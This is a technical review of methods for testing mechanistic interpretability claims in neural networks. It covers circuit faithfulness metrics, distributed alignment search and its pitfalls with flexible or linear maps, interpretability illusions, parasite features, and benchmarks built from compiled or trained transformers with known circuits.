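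They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token appeared in the training data, plus a control group of tokens sampled by frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each model and each of the five groups, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

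When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, the circuits no longer appeared specialised. Edges that ACDC had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In all the models except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the model's internal representations could be swapped between bands. Repeated searches within a single band also found different edges, but the resulting circuits behaved the same way.

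To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different parts for copying and recall, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

This is good evidence that different edges do not imply different mechanisms. It is slightly too weak to show that there is only one mechanism, because the tests could miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy and did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a head. Copying is also a simple task. For IOI, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note, Franco and colleagues found in 2026 that circuits traced for individual prompts fall into families, which may reflect real differences between sentence templates.

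A common scoring shortcut had helped to hide the overlap. If a circuit contains an edge from one head to another, many studies test the circuit with all of the first head's outgoing edges, including those the search had deleted. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Most of the accuracy of a circuit tested this way may therefore come from edges outside the circuit.

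### When the worse circuit scores higher

Searches use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so how it ranks them matters even more than its absolute values. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits with the same number of edges or heads, which rules out size as an explanation for any difference. They started from four published circuits, including IOI and Greater-Than, and ten circuits from semi-synthetic networks with known mechanisms. They made alternatives by swapping parts of each circuit, from a single part up to 75% of them, for parts outside it.

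For each circuit, they measured faithfulness on 100 prompts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They then used 100 new prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for Greater-Than, a correct answer. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

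With activations patched in from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits for the published tasks and 0.7 to 16.3% for the semi-synthetic ones. With zero ablation, the figure for Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. In these misranked pairs, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher gave a correct answer 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. Among circuits found by four automated search methods for the published tasks, faithfulness misranked 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

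Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well by handling these unusual inputs. To support this explanation, they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases of misranking, which reversed the ranking in 96.

Context distortion is unlikely to explain every case, because the two measures can disagree without it. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 gets the answer wrong, but its KL divergence from the model is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 gets the answer right, but its divergence is 0.49. Many of the misranked pairs under ordinary patching were also close. For IOI, the average loss was 2.75 percentage points.

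Geng and colleagues also calculate the measure on new prompts by patching everything outside the circuit, so it is another intervention score and not a direct view of the mechanism. Their results show convincingly that the choice of ablation and metric can determine which circuit scores best, but they are weaker evidence about which circuit is closer to the computation in the intact model.

### Error bounds for a moving target

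All these scores are averages over a sample of prompts and interventions. Researchers often look at results as they come in, stop when the score seems settled, or concentrate on cases where the explanation seems to fail. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under these practices, but *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid.

If a researcher fixes the number of tests at 1,000 in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound puts the true average within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. If the researcher may check after every test and stop at any time, Asiaee's simplest bound is 9.5 points. It is wider because it has to account for every opportunity to stop at a lucky moment.

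A researcher who deliberately tests more interventions where failures are likely must also correct the average for that choice. Suppose failures are concentrated in a group that makes up 10% of the interventions, and the researcher draws half of the tests at random from all interventions and the other half from this group. The group then makes up 55% of the tests. To recover the original average, each test from the group gets a weight of 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.90/0.45, or 2. The largest possible weight is 2, so the simple bound doubles to about 19 points. A method that takes account of how much the scores vary cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments on image classifiers and the IOI circuit.

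These bounds apply to a score under a stated choice of prompts and interventions. Miller and colleagues could have used them to tell which differences between ablation methods were more than chance, but not to decide which method to use. Because the bounds require scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee cuts off any patching recovery above 100%. As a result, a circuit that greatly overshoots the full model on some prompts gets the same score on those prompts as a circuit that matches it exactly.

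## Evidence from searching activations for an algorithm's variables

The circuit studies of GPT-2 small started with parts of the network and worked towards an algorithm. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) labels "what-then-where". The search uses an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, so that each variable can have its own coordinates. Researchers then swap the values of those coordinates between inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Whether they find the algorithm depends heavily on which maps they allow.

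### Learning a rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). They illustrate the problem it solves with a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 (positive means "true")

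The obvious algorithm has one variable for each input and combines them with AND. To test whether h₁ holds the variable for x₁, we can use the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). In the algorithm, copying the variable from the source makes both variables 1, so the answer becomes "true". In the network, h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its value of 0.94. The output is −0.26, which means "false". This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for h₁ is 94%.

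The weights in this network are the sine and cosine of 20°, and rotating the activations back by 20° solves the problem:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Now y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. For the same base and source, swapping y₁ changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating this back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true". All 16 combinations now agree with the algorithm.

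In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. The network runs on a base and a source input, and a rotation matrix re-expresses both sets of activations.
3. The block of coordinates for one variable moves from the source to the base. The method rotates the result back and lets the rest of the network run.
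4. The algorithm undergoes the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

Training changes only the rotation, not the network or the algorithm. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

### Sameness in one network, words in another

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to the task with two pairs of objects, which they call hierarchical equality. The network had three layers and represented each object by a random vector. It answered perfectly, even for objects it had not seen in training. They tried three algorithms, which differ in the variables they compute on the way to the answer. For a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates for the intervention, the IIA was:

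| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pair is the same | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Guessing scores about 0.50. A search over groups of neurons without rotation reached only 0.60 for the algorithm in the top row. The scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data that DAS used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly too high.

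Even with a perfect score, the coordinates for "the first pair is the same" might hold the two objects themselves, which later layers then compare. Copying both objects from the source would also copy their relation, so the test would give the same result. Geiger and colleagues checked this by learning a second rotation within these coordinates to look for the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.51, so the coordinates seem to hold the relation and not the objects.

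The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an older language model used here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone in a car" follows from "someone in a taxi". DAS found a variable for whether one word implies the other ("taxi" implies "car"), with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split this variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 98%. The model had stored the two words but had not yet computed how they are related. So a variable found with an IIA of 100% may be a stored answer or only the information needed to compute it.

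They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer at chance. In small ones, no rotation raised the IIA. When the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input, the IIA did rise, because a large random network contains many accidental structures that the search can find. Geiger and colleagues took the result as reassurance that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. But it is at least as much a reason to worry that a search with too much freedom can raise the IIA even in a network that has not learned the task.

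### A map from any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how far that warning goes. DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. They proved that if we really allow any map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. All finite texts are countable in this sense.
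2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The XOR network violates the second assumption. Its middle layer has the same activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map could recover x₁ from them. Large models rarely lose information so completely. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights meet the assumption with probability 1. The third assumption can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary and few dimensions might be unable to produce some tokens. In practice, language models seem able to produce all of them.

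A simplified version of the argument treats the map as a lookup table. We number the inputs and give the new coordinates two blocks, each holding the input's number, so input 4 becomes (4, 4) and input 7 becomes (7, 7). Copying the first block from input 7 into a run on input 4 gives (7, 4), which no input produces. We can therefore let the map translate (7, 4) back into any activations we like, and we choose activations that make the network give the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.

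The second assumption lets the map identify each input from its activations, and the third guarantees that every answer has activations that produce it. The fifth is needed for combinations like (4, 4), which the map must translate back into the network's real activations. The map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to turn the activations the map supplies into the corresponding output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

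### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and that map might be impossible to learn in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. These networks are invertible, like rotations, but far more flexible.

They first returned to hierarchical equality. Rotations reproduced the pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found, in which the two comparisons are easy to locate in the first layer and disappear by the third. Reversible networks, which are more flexible maps, gave a nearly perfect IIA in all three layers. The results with rotations therefore suggest that the comparisons are in layer 1, while the results with reversible networks are consistent with any layer. The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on an untrained network.

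The score for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem applies to this algorithm too, and further tests suggested that the activations contained the object's identity. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small to use that information.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the text stops before that person's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The smaller models had a lower IIA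 after training than before, possibly because their activations had become less varied and so less useful to the map.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because IIA scores only runs with interventions made through the map. An untrained model answers at random without an intervention, but a flexible map can learn which activations push it towards "Juana".

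For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues followed the scores through training. The model began to get the task right after about 3,000 steps. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect from the start, while with rotations it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This could mean that the model encodes the variable linearly and that rotations are the right maps. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even they can contribute something that isn't in the model.

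Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss variables that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow nonlinear maps too, a perfect score is very little evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Probes raised the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers, and researchers never settled how powerful a probe should be.

One experiment suggests that testing the maps on new names could help solve this problem. The flexible maps did badly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. They had apparently learned facts about particular names, much as the lookup table does, rather than a general way of reading the variable.

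### Whether a match has to predict anything

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues made this kind of failure central to their reply. As with the circuit M*, they accept that the network implements the algorithm but doubt that saying so explains much. A contrived map would be as good as any other for explaining one fixed list of inputs and outputs. In practice, we want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training, and most tasks have no complete list of cases.

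In their example, a child can do the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and also knows up from down. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows, because only the input to one comparison has changed. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the variable never meant "same" in general. A lookup table has no entry for arrows, so it makes no prediction about them.

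 The word "implements" can be as permissive as one likes, provided that people who use it also check new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues add that the contrived maps were strikingly hard to learn, even with reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but not of the other two algorithms for hierarchical equality or of the Pythia models, where the flexible maps were nearly perfect. The difficulty of learning contrived maps therefore offers little protection against them, and the reply has to depend on prediction.

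Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables found with ordinary, linear DAS could be used to predict which questions Llama-3-8B-Instruct would get wrong after a change that should not matter, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars or using names from another language. Such changes lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%.

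Their best method takes the variable's coordinates from a new input and inserts them into several inputs that the model has already answered correctly. If the answers change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable correctly for the new input, and its answer is probably right. They scored the forecasts by the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

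On sentences about givers and receivers with names from another language, the method scored 0.997, compared with at most 0.77 for the model's own confidence and 0.61 for a probe on the last token. Across ten such changes to the inputs in five tasks, the method scored highest in eight, and its average score was almost 14% higher than earlier methods' average. It did less well where researchers know little about the algorithm. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it was no better than the model's confidence when the format stayed the same.

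This is good evidence that DAS can find variables that matter beyond the data used to find them. But some coordinates in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing between coordinates with a similar IIA by how well they predict errors.

### A direction that works only when patched

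Rotations are much less powerful than lookup tables, but they can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch along a single direction can control a model's output even if the model never uses that direction.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Patching either coordinate from A into B has no effect, because the first is unused and the second doesn't change.

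Now patch along the diagonal between the two, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two prompts differ by √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 × v, or (1, 1), to B's activations:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the output changes. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1) and changes the output the other way. The patch combines a disconnected direction, which accounts for the difference between the prompts, with a dormant direction, which accounts for the effect on the output. The diagonal therefore looks exactly like a variable that distinguishes A from B and controls the answer, although a different direction is responsible for each.

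Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs to be common in MLP layers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. In the task with Mary and John, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues had given that layer almost no role in their circuit analysis. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues found a direction for the same information in the residual stream and confirmed by further experiments that the model uses it.

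The illusion may also explain why other researchers had found that editing a fact in a language model can work even in a layer that does not store the fact. A patch along one direction has roughly the same effect as a small change to the weights, so an edit in such a layer can work by activating a dormant path.

### The case for the defence

Makelov and colleagues (2023) tested a direction by splitting it into a part that later weights can read and a part that they can't, then patching only the readable part. If most of the effect disappeared, they called the direction illusory. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and argued that this test also labels correct directions illusory.

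Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies its input x. Its three neurons have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2 times the second plus the third. The natural explanation is that the third neuron carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Neurons after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
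| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Readable part of the third neuron's direction | (1, 0.32, 1.16) | 1.8 |

The readable part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the third neuron would count as an illusion under the test. However, this figure depends on leaving the readable part as a short vector, whereas patching along a direction normally requires scaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues mention that Makelov and colleagues' code does this scaling and say that it would make the result worse. But with scaling, the neurons become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes. The halfway direction then passes too, because this network has only one readable direction. The toy network therefore does show that the test can fail to separate good directions from bad ones, though not quite in the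 way that Wu and colleagues say.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the language model experiment is stronger. The directions that DAS found in GPT-2's MLP layers had an IIA of 0 to 4.2%, in a model that gets about 92% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on the average change in the logit difference. A patch can shift the logits noticeably without often changing which name has the higher logit. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything, and report an IIA of about 85% in a larger model, even on unfamiliar inputs.

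The remaining disagreement is about the halfway direction, which gives a perfect copy in the toy network by using a neuron that is otherwise always 0. Wu and colleagues would call this a fact about the network's geometry and a second way of describing how it copies its input, while Makelov and colleagues would say that the experimenter created the path. This is much like the disagreement over the circuit M*, which matched M only after someone had added a comparison to it. Makelov and colleagues seem right if the question is how the unmodified network gets its answer, because no ordinary run sends a signal through the second neuron.

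*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats such cases as part of a wider problem, in which interventions produce activations the network doesn't otherwise have. Some divergence is harmless because the network's output doesn't depend on what changed. In the toy network, moving the first neuron from 1 to 3 is harmless, but moving the second from 0 to 2 is "pernicious", in the paper's term, because it activates a hidden path.

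### Gender that controls verbs

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which rejecting every intervention that produces unnatural activations would not avoid these problems. A parasite feature joins two directions that a model uses for unrelated purposes. One direction distinguishes inputs by some property, and the other steers the output.

Their example is an absurd grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A competent model does not follow this rule, so a search of its activations should not find it.

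Suppose a model has a coordinate g for gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and a coordinate n for number, −1 for singular and 1 for plural. It predicts "are" if n is positive. "Man" is then (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Consider this invertible linear map:

z₁ = g

z₂ = n − g

In the new coordinates, "man" is (−1, 0) and "woman" is (1, −2). Copying z₁ from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0). Adding z₁ and z₂ to recover n gives 1, so the model predicts "are". Copying z₁ the other way gives n = −3, and the model predicts "is". Although z₁ encodes only gender, swapping it controls the verb because the map keeps n − g fixed, so n changes whenever g does.

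The patched activations, g = 1 and n = 1, are exactly those for "women". They look natural, except that the prompt was about one man.

A rotation is more limited. In this example it can move n by at most half the difference in g, which would bring n from −1 to 0, on the boundary. If the model represented singular subjects with n = −0.5 instead, a 45° rotation would make it produce "are".

Sutter and colleagues proved a general version for invertible linear maps. It requires a direction that separates the inputs by the property and a direction that steers the output, and the two may not lie on the same line. It also requires that

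gap / spread > (max + s) / 2d

Here *spread* is the largest difference between two inputs of the same group along the separating direction, and *d* is each group's distance from the dividing point. Along the steering direction, *s* is the threshold beyond which the output is certain, *max* is the largest value any input reaches, and *gap* is the smallest distance between an input and the threshold. The condition is needed because a map that amplifies the difference between groups also amplifies the differences within them, which must not change the output. If the condition holds, some linear map makes the false algorithm pass, even when the two directions are at right angles. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

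They then looked for the gender rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. This combination strongly controlled the verb in sentences not used in the search, while rotations alone had a weaker effect.

This case would be unlikely to mislead researchers, because the model ordinarily outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter", which contradicts the rule. Researchers are more likely to be misled when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

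### Carrying the one

Addition with carrying is such an algorithm. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens, which gives 91. The variable of interest records whether there is a carry. If we replace its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer to 27 + 64 should change to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. According to the MIB benchmark paper, it was plausible that the model has a carry variable, but searches using rotations had failed to find one. Sutter and colleagues found one with a slightly more flexible map, and swapping it changed the tens digit as expected under the carry algorithm. From this result alone, a reader would probably conclude that the model carries the one and that earlier searches had used too weak a map.

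Sutter and colleagues did two further tests in layer 20, where the effect was strongest. First they removed both coordinates from the activations. If the model relied on this variable to add, its accuracy should have fallen sharply, at least on sums with a carry. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates instead left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The 0.3-point drop is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so the coordinates may contribute something, but the model doesn't depend on them.

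This test has a known weakness, since other parts of a model can take over when one is missing. Sutter and colleagues therefore also plotted the two coordinates, moved prompts to points across the plane, and recorded how the answer changed. The sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal, while the answer changed by +10 or −10 along the other. So the direction that separates the two kinds of sum differs from the one that changes the answer.

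In the same plot for a real rule, that a verb agrees in number with its subject, singular subjects lay in the region where the model predicts singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region where it predicts plural verbs. The plot for the gender rule looked like the one for the carry variable.

Other experiments fit the same explanation. The direction that detects a carry could also be joined to directions that change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would need. In another test, the topic of a review, food or entertainment, could be made to control whether the model treated the review as positive or negative.

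The results undermine the inference that a high IIA means the carry variable is present in those coordinates. They don't prove that Llama has no carry variable, since it might encode one in a way that linear maps can't find.

### What the checks catch and miss

Sun and Toneva describe a match under intervention as necessary for an interpretation but not sufficient. The studies above support four additional checks, and each has gaps that another can partly fill:

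| Check | What it would expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on an untrained network | Maps flexible enough to supply the algorithm themselves | Parasite features, which use directions that the model learned in training |
| Test on new kinds of input | Maps that memorised names or other details | Parasite features, which worked on unseen sentences of the same kind |
| Remove the coordinates and measure accuracy | Variables that the model does not need | Variables that it does use but can replace |
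| Plot how the output changes across the coordinates | Separate directions for detecting a property and changing the output | Variables that need too many coordinates to plot |

The value of the second check depends on the choice of new inputs. Testing more sentences built from the same template provides little evidence, while changing the language or format, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, is a much more demanding test. The third check is impossible for something like the gender rule, because the model has no correct performance to lose.

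All of these checks depend on someone having thought of the right algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without saying what it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, one network's activations should resemble the other's about as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

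One test of this method used transformers built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the task with Mary and John, models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 within their families but only 0.13 across them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method treats two sets of activations as similar if a linear function can turn one into the other, so it too relies on an assumption about how networks encode information.

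## Evidence from systems that are fully known or fully searchable

Nobody knows the true algorithm of GPT-2 or Llama, so when a method finds a circuit or variable in these models, researchers can only compare the method with other methods. To see how often a method is right, they need a system they already understand, or one small enough that they can try every possible explanation.

### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

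In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording treated the MOS 6502, a computer chip that ran the Apple I and early Atari consoles, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors up to adders and registers. An earlier project had photographed it and reconstructed its wiring so accurately that a simulation of its 3,510 transistors could run video games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

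For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame:

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

(The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) Every transistor does something basic, such as helping to add two bits, and disabling it makes a game fail if the game happens to need that operation. Someone who knew nothing about chips might instead conclude that some of the 186 were specialised for Donkey Kong. With other games, different transistors would probably look specialised.

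To test for tuning, Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as neurons in visual cortex are tuned to particular stimuli. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that switching rate and brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

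They used an algorithm that sorts cells by their wiring, and it found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups reflected both local and global wiring. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, and it gave both true and false links. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

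A shortage of data can't explain these failures, because Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring and the state of every transistor at every moment. They attribute the failures more to the choice of behaviours. A game uses most of the chip at once, and they think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Circuit researchers try something similar when they compare two sentences that differ only in a name.

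The study is strong evidence against inferring what a part does from lesions and correlations alone. It provides much less evidence about interchange interventions, because none of its analyses started from a proposed algorithm. Jonas and Kording note that if they had known processors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

### Why not knowing the answer can help

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip, which is less like a brain. Artificial networks, like brains, consist of many simple units that combine weighted inputs in parallel, but researchers can record and change everything in them. They don't have to work the way brains do, as long as they satisfy the assumptions of the method being tested.

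Lindsay also sees an advantage in not knowing a network's algorithm beforehand, because a method that uncovers something nobody expected has passed a harder test. Researchers who know the answer may unconsciously steer their analysis towards it, and if they design the test system themselves, they will probably choose the sort of tidy mechanism their methods already find.

When the correct explanation of a system is unknown, researchers have to judge an analysis method by further experiments. Lindsay proposes four grades: no interpretable result, some intuition, a result clear enough to suggest an experiment, and a result that the experiment confirms. In one example, a network classifies noisy images of digits, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and to the noise. If the separation is real, removing the noise patterns should improve the network's accuracy.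 Lindsay also wants researchers to list their planned tests in advance and report every failure, since a method that worked in ten published cases may have failed in fifty unpublished ones.

This is a sensible standard, but several explanations may make the same confirmed prediction, and the experiment can't show how many do. Measuring how often a method finds the right explanation still requires networks that were built to work in a known way.

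### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One program computes, at every position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
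frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line works on each token separately, so it becomes an MLP layer. The other two become an attention head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and averages their values of `is_x`. For the text "x a c x", this gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

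The residual stream of the compiled model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Every variable has its own dimensions throughout the model, so anyone can read the algorithm from the activations.

Trained networks are rarely so tidy, so Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled ones more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only a matrix that translates between the full stream and the smaller one. Training rewarded correct outputs and penalised departures from the original activations at each layer. The "x"-counting model still worked with six dimensions. It kept separate directions for the variables it needed and dropped the ones for irrelevant letters.

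For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its activations and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a match. The original had a separate dimension for each position to which a number might move, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Since Marr's algorithmic level includes how a system represents its variables, this is arguably a change of algorithm. At least, the program Lindner and colleagues had compiled no longer described the model exactly, even though they had trained very little of the model and had explicitly rewarded it for staying the same.

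### Training a network around a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch to contain a chosen circuit. They started from interchange intervention training, in which a researcher assigns each variable of an algorithm to part of the network. Training replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, makes the matching replacement in the network, and penalises the network when its output differs from the algorithm's.

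This has a loophole, because the swaps never touch parts of the network that have no assigned variable. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and the part assigned to this value computes it correctly. Two unassigned parts compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. For an input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Every swap of the assigned part gives the right answer. But if we take the value of the part that computes x from a run on 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so a part that is supposed to play no role can change the answer.

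Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping an unassigned part changes the output. They built 85 compiled programs and a simplified version of the circuit for choosing between Mary and John into 86 small transformers, one per model. In the 17 models they checked most closely, swapping a head or MLP layer outside the circuit changed the output in at most 9% of cases, and usually in none.

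Even when the circuit is known, which parts matter depends on the kind of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead of swapping their values, some parts outside the circuit mattered a great deal. In one model, zeroing the median outside part changed the output 75% of the time. Their penalty allows an outside part to add the same constant on every input. Zeroing removes that constant and swapping preserves it, so a part can matter only under zero ablation, as in the compiled networks that Miller and colleagues tested.

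### How well search methods recover the circuit

Before such networks existed, researchers often tested automated searches against circuits that people had found by hand. Gupta and colleagues show why this is unreliable. In GPT-2 small, some heads outside the published Mary-and-John circuit affect the model's answer more than some heads inside it. The reference circuit usually used for scoring also omits the first MLP layer, which has a very large effect.

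They compared five search methods on 16 of the planted circuits, scoring each method by the chance that it ranked a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns a mask over the nodes. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the mask method about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison using hand-found circuits had shown little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, the fast gradient method, did badly. A refined version that averages gradients over several points between two inputs did about as well as ACDC, although a modest difference could easily be missed with only 16 circuits.

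The poor results for the simpler gradient methods may be partly an artefact of the test networks. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer. A method that relies on gradients could therefore fail on them but work well on an ordinary model.

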